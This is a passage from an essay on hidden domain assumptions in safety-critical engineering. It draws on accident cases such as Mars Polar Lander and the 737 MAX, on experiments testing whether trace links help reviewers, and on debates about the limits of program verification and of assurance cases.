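| 1. Sample the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry to keep the processor load constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
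| 1, continued. Do not use the data until 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40) | *none* |
| 2. Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that appear to have failed | When enabling touchdown detection, mark a sensor as bad if it indicates contact on two consecutive reads |
| 3. Base the touchdown decision on two consecutive readings from one sensor | Generate the landing event after two consecutive reads from any good sensor |

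The missing rule was the last sentence of a numbered requirement. A traceability matrix with one row per numbered requirement would have shown that requirement as traced, because its sentence about sampling did reach the software specification. The engineers would have needed a separate row for each statement to expose the omission. Nobody tested the rule in unit or system tests because it wasn't in the software specification.

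The rule also didn't state its purpose, which was to protect against failed sensors and false signals. A programmer could have read "do not use the data" as permission to store a reading at 1,500 metres and act on it at 40 metres, which is what the software did. The investigators thought that a unit test would have caught the fault if protection from false signals had been an explicit software requirement, but they concluded only that a test of the rule as written could have caught it.

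Some people on the project knew the missing fact, because a leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later a group reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there and nobody mentioned the false signals. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the flight software running, and saw no false signals because the sensors were wired incorrectly. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but didn't repeat the unfolding test.

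The last opportunity to catch the error came just before the landing. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had asked more than 50 senior experts to list everything that could go wrong during the descent, and their list included a premature touchdown signal. The experts had no remaining concerns after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software, but that description was wrong.

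A test engineer working on the next lander found the fault by accident. He pressed the touchdown button too early and let go, and the engines later shut down prematurely. Adding one line of code that resets the indicator on each cycle corrects the fault.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX accidents involved an assumption about people. MCAS, a flight control function that Boeing added, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It used only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly. The crews lost control, and 346 people died.

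Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS during certification. It recorded the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem, pull against it, trim the aircraft back and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser (the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled). On that basis it rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on how Boeing had tested this assumption. In the simulator, Boeing's pilots experienced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real aircraft, the faulty sensor reading also triggers a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The tests omitted these warnings, so they measured how pilots respond to one clear problem, while the accident crews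 had to identify that problem among several others. The board recommended that Boeing reassess its assumptions with every alert included, and that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots.

Boeing changed MCAS during development, extending it to low speeds and letting it move the stabiliser further. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing hadn't consistently updated the safety documents after these changes, and hadn't adequately reviewed or validated the design assumptions. It also found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another, so FAA staff didn't understand the function well enough to assess it independently.

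A US House committee later reported that, in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the outcome catastrophic. That result would clearly have belonged in an assumption register with a field for contrary evidence.

This assumption was linked but badly validated, and later design changes made the old analysis outdated. A tool that marks links as suspect after an edit might have helped with the design changes, if a link ran from the pilot-response assumption to the limits on stabiliser movement. It would have done little about the gaps in the simulator tests. An auditor would have found a justification attached to the assumption, and would still have had to ask what the tests left out.

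The pilots could not check the assumption either, because their manual didn't describe MCAS. In van Lamsweerde's terms, their response was an expectation. A procedure existed to support it, but nobody had told the crews that MCAS could make that procedure necessary.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air suddenly pitched down. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports that the event lasted four or five seconds and that, according to preliminary data, it happened during a switchover between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll.

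Four weeks later, Airbus warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls need (Fortune, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, 2025). The fix might affect about 6,000 jets. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify computers running L104 software before the next passenger flight. At first, the only permitted replacement was version L103+.

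The cause is still unsettled. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July by the European regulator EASA, cites a preliminary Airbus assessment that a malfunction of the affected computer was a "possible contributing factor". The directive doesn't mention radiation. The US safety board's factual report, reproduced by the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025), refers to "a concern with ELAC software design", and the investigation remains open.

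Some of those who suspect radiation doubt that it came from the sun. SIDC's *Single event upset*, from a Belgian solar research centre, notes that no solar proton storm was in progress in late October. Most of the specialists it cites think a high-energy cosmic ray more likely flipped bits in the computer's memory. It also mentions an Airbus A330 that pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean in 2008. Australian investigators judged a radiation strike extremely unlikely in that case, and blamed the accident partly on a design limitation in the flight control software.

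Responsibility is also disputed. Passengers have claimed in court that the system's design was defective and unreasonably dangerous, according to Aviation A2Z's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus After A320 Suddenly Loses Altitude* (2026).

If the radiation explanation is right, the design relied on stored values changing only when the program changed them, or on a check to catch any other changes. Row-hammer attacks violate a similar assumption in verified kernels. The return to L103+ suggests that something in L104 made the system more vulnerable, but EASA's directive doesn't explain how the two versions differ. Nobody outside the investigation can yet tell whether the engineers stated an assumption about stored values, or whether a software change invalidated it.

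### Could a trace link have exposed the faults?

The judgements in the last column are estimates, since no investigator ran the experiment.

| Case | What the engineers assumed | How the assumption failed | Could a trace link have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, conversion | BH stays within 16 bits | Stated but not linked; true on Ariane 4, later outdated | Probably, if the link led to trajectory data |
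| Ariane 5, backup | A unit that stops has a random hardware fault, which its twin won't share | Unstated | Only if the engineers had to record a reason for the shutdown rule |
| Mars Polar Lander | The software ignores contact signals from high altitude | Stated but not linked; the reason for the rule was unstated | Yes, for the dropped sentence, if each sentence had its own link |
| 737 MAX | Pilots quickly recognise and correct unintended MCAS activation | Linked but poorly validated; outdated after design changes | Partly: it could have flagged the changes, but not the unrealistic tests |
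| A320 recall | Possibly that stored data stays intact, or that a check catches any corruption | Unknown | Too early to judge |

Hindsight makes all of these links look easier to follow than they were. An investigator works back from the wreckage to one variable or one sentence, but a reviewer before the flight sees it among thousands of other items, most of which are fine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems and that errors of this type are hard to detect. On Mars Polar Lander, the experts had the correct failure on their list but accepted a wrong answer about it.

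Accident reports are also a biased sample. They cover cases where links were absent or didn't help, and leave out faults that engineers found by following a link and then fixed. Without a count of those faults, nobody can calculate how often links work or whether they justify the time spent maintaining them.

*Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) comes closest to such a count. It examines anomaly reports from eight JPL spacecraft projects, including Mars Polar Lander. Integration and system testing for the Mars Exploration Rovers produced 218 reports that engineers resolved by changing the flight software, and 46 of these (21%) involved a missing or incomplete requirement. For seven spacecraft already in flight, the figure was 11 of 44 critical reports (25%). Many of the gaps found in testing concerned timing or start-up, where one component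 depended on another in an unspecified way. In flight, the causes were failing hardware and unusual events, such as an unexpected cloud of debris that temporarily blinded one spacecraft.

Engineers find many missing requirements before they lose a spacecraft. Lutz and Mikulski recommend explicit links from requirements to operating procedures as well as to software, partly because projects sometimes handle a new requirement by telling operators to avoid a situation. But their data can't show how much existing links helped engineers find missing requirements, because they classified each report by what triggered the anomaly and what the engineers changed, and didn't record whether anyone had used a trace link. The testing forms also begin at integration, so they wouldn't include a fault caught earlier by comparing a requirement with a design.

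## Do trace links help reviewers find a missing or wrong assumption?

An experiment that gives trace links to some people and withholds them from others can show what Lutz and Mikulski's anomaly reports couldn't. Researchers have run a few such experiments, but most measured something other than whether a reviewer notices a bad assumption. Links might help a programmer finish a change sooner, or help a team produce code with fewer defects, without helping an auditor decide whether an aircraft's wheels always turn when it is moving on a runway.

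### Faster maintenance

Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?*, asked 71 people to repeat real maintenance tasks from two third-party software projects. Participants had trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on their understanding of the problem rather than their programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. itemis, a company that sells traceability software, reports that participants solved 461 tasks in total.

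The 50% is a relative gain, so if people without links solved 40 of every 100 tasks, people with links would have solved 60. That is a large effect for a controlled experiment, though the 24% doesn't count the time spent making and updating the links. Paper sketches also leave out compiling and testing, when people without links might have caught some of their mistakes.

Someone with a maintenance task already knows what should change and mainly needs to find out where. For example, the task might be to make the reverse-thrust software ignore wheel pulses that last less than a tenth of a second. The programmer can follow a link from the requirement to the routine that counts pulses, then make the change quickly and correctly without considering how the wheels behave on a flooded runway.

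### Fewer defects

*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarises a follow-up study of medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component, the researchers measured how well the existing links supported a particular development activity and compared the result with the component's number of defects. Mäder concludes that traceability "significantly affects the defect rate". *Preventing Defects* (Rempel and Mäder, 2017) also discusses the impact of complete traceability on software quality.

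A comparison of this kind can't support wording that strong, because nobody assigned links to components at random. A team that keeps its links complete may also review its code more carefully and write more tests. Developers may thoroughly link a stable component but not one whose requirements change every week, and the changing component would probably have more defects anyway. Statistical adjustments can account for measured differences, such as component size, but not for unrecorded diligence. The maintenance experiment makes a causal effect more plausible, since people who made more correct changes with links should also leave fewer defects.

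Even if trace links were proven to affect defects, we would still know little about whether they help reviewers find missing or wrong assumptions. A fault is counted only after someone reports it, usually because the program did something they didn't expect. The braking software at Warsaw worked as specified, so a count of departures from its specification could have been zero.

### Faults in a design

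In *Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections*, Briand, Falessi and colleagues (2014) tested whether trace links help safety inspectors judge whether a design meets its safety requirements. Their tool follows the links from a requirement into a set of design diagrams and extracts a slice, the part of the design relevant to that requirement.

*Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing* (Nejati, 2015) was motivated by observations of certification meetings at suppliers of maritime and energy systems, where links were often missing or hard to identify. In its case study, the researchers made 65 links for 30 safety requirements, and the modelling took about 40 hours. Slicing then removed 70% of the operations and half of the activity steps that an inspector would otherwise have had to read.

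In the experiment, master's students inspected a design with faults planted in its structure and behaviour. One group received only the design, and the other also received the relevant slices. The students with slices made more correct decisions, were uncertain less often and needed less effort.

This is the nearest thing to a direct test of links in a safety review, but the faults were in the design. A student could find each one by comparing a requirement with a diagram, and had been given both. To find a false domain assumption, the student would have had to check a statement against facts about the world. Nejati reports a proof that any requirement that holds for a slice also holds for the whole design, so the slice leaves out nothing in the design that could break the requirement. The proof doesn't cover facts outside the design. For example, Lufthansa's advice on approach speeds wouldn't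 have appeared in the full diagrams of the A320's reverser logic or in a slice of them.

### Writing the argument out

Lockerbie, Maiden and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the Impact of Software Requirements on System-Wide Goals*, had analysts write satisfaction arguments on two real projects. One was a tool to warn British air traffic controllers when an aircraft enters controlled airspace without permission. The analysts had already spent six half-day meetings drawing a model of the goals of 25 people, organisations and systems. They then wrote arguments for eight of those goals and recorded 22 domain assumptions, including some they considered important that the model had left out.

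One goal was for controllers to be aware of alerts. In the model, the workstation's display achieved this. The argument also required that the controller be watching the display and that alerts reach the controller in no other way. The new tool couldn't ensure either condition, so both were assumptions about how controllers work.

The other project was a British system for reporting cases of HIV and AIDS. An analyst wrote 22 arguments that used 40 different assumptions. He recorded 27 of the assumptions while building the model and added the other 13 later, while working out how 29 requested changes would affect the system's goals. He said this later work revealed assumptions he had overlooked. The analysis also led the project to revise six of the change requests before implementing them.

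A third of the assumptions were therefore found only when somebody had to use the arguments. But there was no comparison group. The analyst was one of the paper's authors and had five years' experience with the system, and might have found many of the 13 just by looking again.

Some of the 13 may also have been added to save the argument rather than discovered. When a requested change seemed to conflict with a goal, the analyst could sometimes remove the conflict by adding a new domain assumption. Such an assumption, like "aircraft never aquaplane", may repair only the argument.

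The method was less useful for finding wrong assumptions. One argument assumed that patients give clinicians accurate information, including their dates of birth. Recording this assumption lets an auditor question it, but the procedure did not require the analyst to check it against patient records. The requested changes rarely contradicted a recorded assumption. Lockerbie and colleagues suggest this may be because the people who requested them already knew the system well.

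Formal modelling can expose gaps in a similar way. Easterbrook and colleagues reported in 1998 that formal models of spacecraft requirements revealed errors that inspection and traceability analysis had missed. The modelling came after those checks, so another round of inspection might have found some of the same errors, but checking the links had still not caught them.

### A wrong fact in a model

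The best evidence on wrong assumptions comes from an experiment without trace links. *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (Savoie and Frey, 2012) tested whether engineers would notice a false fact in a simulation when nobody had told them to look for one. The 54 engineers worked at Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, and half had at least 12 years' experience. Each tried to make a simulated catapult land a ball 2.44 metres away by choosing between two settings for each of seven factors, such as the launch angle and the number of rubber bands.

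In a catapult simulation, Savoie and Frey swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms, so changing the arm moved the ball in the wrong direction. They told the engineers to treat the simulation as if a colleague had just given it to them.

Half of the engineers changed one factor at a time. The others followed a standard statistical plan in which any two runs differed in four of the seven factors. The plan gives more precise estimates from the same number of runs but makes each result harder to judge by eye. When Savoie and Frey questioned the engineers afterwards, 14 of the 27 who had changed one factor at a time identified the arm as the problem, compared with 1 of the other 27. Knowing the physics also helped, but less than changing one factor at a time.

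Savoie and Frey's explanation is that people judge a new result by starting from an earlier one and adjusting. If only the arm has changed, an engineer needs to predict only one effect, that a heavier arm will throw the ball less far. If four factors have changed, the engineer has to estimate four effects and add them up, which few people do in their heads.

The swapped masses were a wrong domain assumption built into a model, like the speed of 19 metres per second in the Lean example. A good trace link might help in the same way as changing one factor, by letting the reviewer consider one claim and one reason at a time, but this is only an analogy. Even in the better group, 13 of 27 experienced engineers missed the mistake, although the arm had the third-largest effect on where the ball landed.

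### Assumptions that nobody writes down

Savoie and Frey also count omitting an important phenomenon as a mistake, but they didn't deliberately introduce such an omission. Albayrak, Kurtoğlu and Bıçakçı came closer to doing so in *Incomplete Software Requirements and Assumptions Made by Software Engineers* (2009). They gave 251 engineers at eight companies in Turkey a one-sentence requirement with deliberate gaps. The requirement was for a program to list the even numbers below whatever positive number a user enters. The form had an instruction in capital letters to write down any questions or assumptions.

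The engineers wrote down 1.5 assumptions on average. The most common one was about where the list of even numbers should stop, and at most 44% of the engineers raised it. Under a literal reading of the requirement, the list never stops, because every negative even number is also below the number the user entered. Experience made little difference, since ten more years of work added about 0.7 of an assumption.

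The exercise was trivial and took about 15 minutes, so some engineers may not have taken much care over it. Their explanations in interviews are still informative. They said they stated an assumption when they found a gap while working through their algorithm, but did not mention gaps that would be easy to fix later. A satisfaction argument makes people work through the steps in much the same way, but it can't make them record a gap they think is minor.

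Giving each reviewer a specific task can also expose gaps. In perspective-based reading, one person designs tests from the requirements, another sketches a design and a third writes a user manual. A reviewer writing a test for the railway crossing must decide how fast the test train is going, and may then notice that the speed is missing from the requirements.

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tested the technique with NASA software developers. The requirements documents were 16 to 27 pages long and contained 15 to 29 planted defects. The developers worked alone, and the researchers then combined their results to simulate teams. Teams with three different perspectives found significantly more of the defects than teams using NASA's usual method. Everyone had used the usual method first, though, so practice might explain part of the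 improvement.

### Can links mislead a reviewer?

No published experiment appears to have directly measured whether trace links help people find a wrong or missing domain assumption. Related studies give some reason to expect them to help with wrong ones. A link puts the claim beside its reason. A reviewer who reads "trains travel at less than 72 km/h" next to "source: the 2015 timetable" can check whether the timetable still supports the claim. A clause with no link also stands out, so the reviewer can ask whether the modeller invented it.

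Trace links from requirements back to their origins, such as an interview or a regulation, seem the most useful for checking assumptions. *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability (2022)*, which combines a literature review with a practitioner survey, finds that the benefits of such links depend strongly on who uses them, for what task and in what kind of project.

The main objection to trace links is that they may give reviewers false confidence. A traceability matrix with a mark in every row looks finished, so a reviewer may spend all the available time confirming the marks and never consider what the matrix leaves out. Mars Polar Lander's missing rule would have been easy to overlook in this way, because it was the last sentence of a requirement that otherwise had a match in the software specification.

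The links themselves may also be wrong. Rempel writes that people make most links by hand, that their mistakes often go undetected, and that links become less accurate as the software changes. Project teams still rely on them for major decisions, including when they judge which parts of a system a change will affect. A reviewer who trusts a wrong link may be worse off than one who has no link and has to look for the source.

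Research on automation describes a similar problem, in which people pay less attention while they follow a fixed procedure. To counter this, Savoie and Frey made their engineers predict each result before seeing it. A reviewer on a project team could likewise write down what evidence would justify an assumption before opening its link, then check whether the link leads to such evidence.

A 1995 experiment that Basili and colleagues summarise gives the reassurance objection mixed support. Reviewers who used a checklist, which is a lot like ticking off a matrix, found no more defects than those who read without guidance. Reviewers who were given a procedure aimed at one class of defect, such as missing functions, found about 35% more defects and were no worse than the rest at finding defects outside that class. So directing reviewers' attention doesn't have to make them miss other defects,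 at least when the procedure makes them work something out. The objection is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true of trace links.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would give reviewers a formal model with planted faults in its assumptions, and vary only the trace links. Every version of the model would come with a successful proof, so reviewers couldn't find a fault just by running the prover. The railway crossing is a convenient example, though a real test should use a larger and less familiar model.

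That condition makes missing assumptions tricky to plant. If the researchers simply deleted the assumption about train speed, the proof would fail and everyone would know. They would need to plant faults like these:

| Fault | In the model | In the background file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | Trains travel at less than 20 metres per second | A timetable with trains at 100 km/h |
| Assumption hidden in a definition | The closing time of the gate is defined as 10 seconds | A winter test in which the gate took 14 seconds |
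| Missing fact | Nothing about cars | A report of a car trapped between the barriers |

All reviewers would receive the background file, because otherwise the experiment would partly measure who already knew about trains. They would also all receive the modeller's reasons for the assumptions. If only the group with links had the reasons, it might do better because of the reasons and not the links.

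The researchers would then divide the reviewers at random into three groups:

- **No links:** the reasons are in an appendix, in no particular order.
- **Matrix:** the same appendix, plus a traceability matrix with a mark in every row.
- **Linked reasons:** each reason is beside the clause that it supports.

Each reviewer should work under only one of these conditions, because people who have learned a better way to read can't easily go back. Basili and colleagues had to teach their new method after the usual one for this reason. Reviewers should know that they are deciding whether to rely on the proof, as a real auditor would, but they shouldn't know how many faults there are. Some of them should receive a model with no planted faults, to show how often links lead people to raise false alarms.

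The researchers would count wrong, hidden and missing assumptions separately, and ask each reviewer how confident they were that the crossing was safe. If links work as their supporters hope, the group with linked reasons should find more wrong assumptions than the group with no links. If the reassurance objection is right, the matrix group will find fewer missing assumptions, or will be more confident without having found more. These could both be true, in which case a project should keep its links but have somebody review the system without them first.

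Such an experiment would need many people. Savoie and Frey calculated that they needed 25 engineers in each group to detect a difference as large as 60% against 20%. Telling 50% from 30% with the same reliability takes about 120 per group, or 360 in all. Only 56 of the roughly 750 engineers they invited agreed to take part, and at that rate recruiting 360 would require about 4,800 invitations. Planting several faults in each model would reduce the number needed, because each reviewer would provide more data. The experiment would still be expensive, since Basili and colleagues put the cost of borrowing a professional developer for two days at more than $1,000 in the 1990s. Students would be cheaper, but they might not know enough about the world to notice a false assumption about it.

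## Can a list of assumptions ever be complete?

Unlike researchers who plant faults in a model, reviewers of a real system don't know how many faults there are to find, so even after a productive search they can't be sure that their list of assumptions is finished.

A list of assumptions is complete relative to a formal model if the proof needs no other premise. A proof checker enforces this. For example, it rejects the proof for the railway crossing if the assumption about train speed is missing.

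To be complete relative to the world, the list would have to include every condition the real crossing depends on. The gate comes down within 10 seconds only if its motor has power, ice hasn't locked the hinge and no lorry has stopped underneath it. Each of those conditions depends on others, and a proof checker can't detect that one is missing from the list.

### McCarthy's rowboat

The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into this difficulty, known as the qualification problem, when he tried to express common sense in logic. In *Circumscription*, he considers what a program must know to cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Anyone can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone else will still think of another.

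McCarthy illustrates the problem with a puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a small boat. An annoying solver keeps raising possibilities that the puzzle's text doesn't rule out. He proposes walking to a bridge upstream. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. When shown the correct solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

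A finite list of conditions can guarantee that the rowboat crosses, though people often take the example to show otherwise. The single condition "nothing prevents the crossing" is enough, but nobody could learn from it what to check. McCarthy's own solution starts from a condition like this. The program assumes that a boat can cross unless something prevents it, and then conjectures that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has.

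He calls this circumscription. If A(P) is a set of facts about a property P, the rule is

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

where Φ can be any other property. If Φ fits all the facts about P and covers nothing outside P, then P covers nothing outside Φ. For the crossing, let P mean "prevents the gate from closing in time", and let the known facts be that ice and power cuts do so. If Φ is "is ice or a power cut", the rule gives the conclusion that nothing else prevents the gate from closing.

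In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but here it can. An engineer who has concluded that only ice and power cuts block the gate has to give up that conclusion on learning that a stopped lorry also blocks it. McCarthy therefore treats the result as a conjecture. A person can assume that nothing unmentioned matters when solving a puzzle about crossing a river, but should treat that as a hypothesis when crossing a real one.

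An engineer could add the conjecture "no unlisted condition prevents the gate from closing in time" to an assumption register. The list would then be complete in a sense, but only because this entry covers whatever the others leave out. Testing could never prove the entry, although a single incident could refute it.

### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

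In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argues that proving the warning system correct would probably not have exposed the problem. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, which must leave most of the world out to be usable. A proof shows that the program agrees with the specification, and Smith wants computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness. It doesn't address how the model relates to the world, which is where systems commonly fail. Simulation has the same limit, because programmers build the simulated world from a model too.

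Even a tiny specification can leave out something its author wanted. In Smith's example, a program must find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, a program that meets the specification may return 1 and 14. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Physical objects are harder to specify. A buyer who specifies a refrigerator's temperature, power, price and volume hasn't ruled out one that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles when the door opens.

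Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, objects that Smith's general conclusion would follow only if every system rested on an approximate model. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers doesn't rest on one, since its subject is mathematics. Leaving something out needn't introduce an error, since "my jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions the pockets. Engineers can also allow for unreliable parts by writing conditional specifications, such as "either the hardware has failed or P holds".

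Ladkin also argues that engineers must have some access to the world apart from their models, or they could never tell whether a model resembled it. An auditor who follows a trace link to a domain assumption relies on the same access.

Most domain assumptions are generalisations, which can be false because they omit an exception. "Every large radar echo from the north-east is a missile" is false because the moon can also produce such an echo. A conditional specification doesn't solve this problem, since somebody still has to judge whether its condition holds. Ladkin accepts that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether a missile warning system does what its users intend. So he refutes the claim that no system can be proved correct, but Smith's argument still applies to systems whose requirements concern the physical world.

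### Fetzer and the limits of applied mathematics

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued more broadly that proof could never guarantee how a program will perform, even in theory. A proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is abstract, but a running program is a physical process. People learn about physical processes through experience, which doesn't give certainty.

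Ten researchers, including Nancy Leveson, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. They denied that their field promised an absolute guarantee, and pointed out that the same reasoning would count against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer replied that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had claimed this kind of guarantee. He wrote that he had concluded only that nobody should pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

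The logician Jon Barwise gave a better reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He accepts the limits Fetzer describes but says they apply to all applied mathematics. A theorem about a model describes the world only as well as the model fits it, and people can have good evidence of a close fit without proving it. Models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the machines.

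Barwise is much less optimistic about the rest of the system. He thinks many "bugs" arise because nobody anticipated a situation in which the program would have to operate. He writes that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the users and surroundings. His reply therefore defends proofs about S but leaves W as the weak point.

McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, makes a similar distinction for a program that controls aircraft landings. Mathematics can settle whether the program clears an aircraft to land only after it receives a signal that the previous aircraft has left the runway. Whether aircraft land safely depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots and airworthy planes. It also depends on every nearby aircraft using the system, a condition that a designer who thinks only about the system's users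 could easily forget.

### Adequate for what?

Engineers can answer McCarthy, Smith and Fetzer by seeking a list of assumptions that is adequate for a stated purpose in stated conditions, rather than one that covers everything. People cross rivers without first ruling out every conceivable hazard. Ladkin notes that Euclidean geometry isn't exactly true of space, but the error is too small to show up when a surface of one square metre is measured to three significant figures.

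Calling a list of assumptions adequate still means claiming that unlisted conditions will rarely cause serious harm, and that claim needs evidence. Smith observes that people usually accept a program because it has worked reliably for some time where they use it. A missile defence system can't have such a trial, so he was right to be especially worried about it.

Engineers can make the claim easier to support by limiting where the system operates. Listing permitted conditions instead of forbidden ones can exclude hazards that nobody thought of. For example, "only on dry asphalt between 5 and 30 °C, on routes where we have tested it" keeps a car away from snow, gravel and flooded fords without naming them, whereas "anywhere except on ice" rules out only ice. Hazards such as spilled oil can still occur within the permitted conditions, and someone, or a run-time monitor, has to notice when the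 car is leaving those conditions.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance when a camera misinterprets an unusual scene. It divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can redesign the car or restrict its use to deal with a known hazardous scenario. The remaining problem is unknown hazardous scenarios, as the moonrise over Thule was until it happened. Engineers have to search for these, often through long road tests, and then argue that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low.

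Statistics can support part of that argument. If a test fleet drives 3 million kilometres without a hazardous event, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per million kilometres, since at that rate the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. This bound covers unlisted conditions as well as listed ones, which no proof can do. However, it assumes that hazardous events are independent and that the test drives resemble later use, so a fleet tested only in California would provide little evidence about black ice.

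### Searching for defeaters

A team that has just finished a safety argument will have trouble seeing the flaws in it. In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby therefore call for a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons why an argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt it. Suppose a safety case for the crossing includes the claim that the gate closes within 10 seconds. A winter test in which the gate took 14 seconds would be a rebutting defeater, and the discovery that every test took place in summer would be an undercutting one.

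*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that a team can reduce confirmation bias by writing a counter-case that argues for the opposite conclusion. The team must then answer each defeater, reduce its effect or accept it openly as a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these rules to a claim that monitoring detects every new type of cyber attack within a day. If nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt about such a claim, the safety case has failed. But Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

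*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number that the team has resolved. The score can't measure completeness, because y leaves out every defeater that nobody found. A team that searched for an hour and resolved all five defeaters it found would score 5|5, while a team that searched for a month and resolved 38 out of 40 would score 38|40. The second team probably knows far more about its system, even though its score looks worse.

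Checking the quality of individual defeaters has the same limitation. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses a data set of 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control and one for the machine that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. People reviewed the defeaters one by one, but even if all 171 were good, the review wouldn't show how many important defeaters were missing.

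An auditor can get some idea of that from a record of the search. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form that records how someone found a defeater, what expertise the contributors had, what event should prompt another look and which challenges were rejected. If the cards for a railway crossing show that nobody involved had maintained one in winter, the auditor knows where to look next. Gohar and colleagues derived 16 criteria for the form from 46 papers and tried it on two case studies. They haven't yet run a user study, so there is no evidence that the cards help people find more defeaters.

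### Asking about what isn't there

Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, explain why even experts overlook omissions. A reviewer with a diagram tends to check whether the things in it are right. Little in the diagram prompts the reviewer to ask whether something is missing altogether. Their remedy is to generate questions from the structure of the model:

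- **Separate categories:** could something belong to both? A traffic model may separate road users from stationary obstacles, but a house on the back of a lorry looks like an obstacle and moves like a road user.
- **Instant changes:** what happens halfway through? A model in which the gate is either up or down leaves out the seconds when it is neither.
- **Pairs of things:** do they affect each other in a way that the model leaves out?
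- **Constants:** is the value really the same everywhere that the model uses it?

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of components. A model with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so Harel and colleagues suggest sampling them or using experience to choose among them. The questions are also based on what the model already contains. If the model of the crossing contained only trains and gates, asking about every pair would never reveal the trapped car.

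Harel and colleagues propose comparing the model with outside knowledge, such as textbooks, regulations, accident reports and the manuals of similar products. They also recommend rereading complaints that developers closed because "everything worked as expected", since each may come from a user who expected something else.

To try out the idea, Harel and colleagues asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4, for the assumptions behind the standard formulas for a pendulum. It listed 13, including a small angle, no friction and a rigid rod, but omitted that the pivot stays still and that the pendulum swings in a single plane. When the researchers asked about these two directly, it gave correct answers, including that both belonged on the list. They turned the omissions into questions for any physical model: which points are fixed, and how many dimensions does the problem have? A checklist can improve in this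 way after every omission, but only if someone notices it. The researchers call their experiments rudimentary, and they didn't measure what share of hidden assumptions the whole method would find.

### Estimating how many are left

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Reviewers can apply this capture-recapture method to assumptions if they work separately and then compare their lists.

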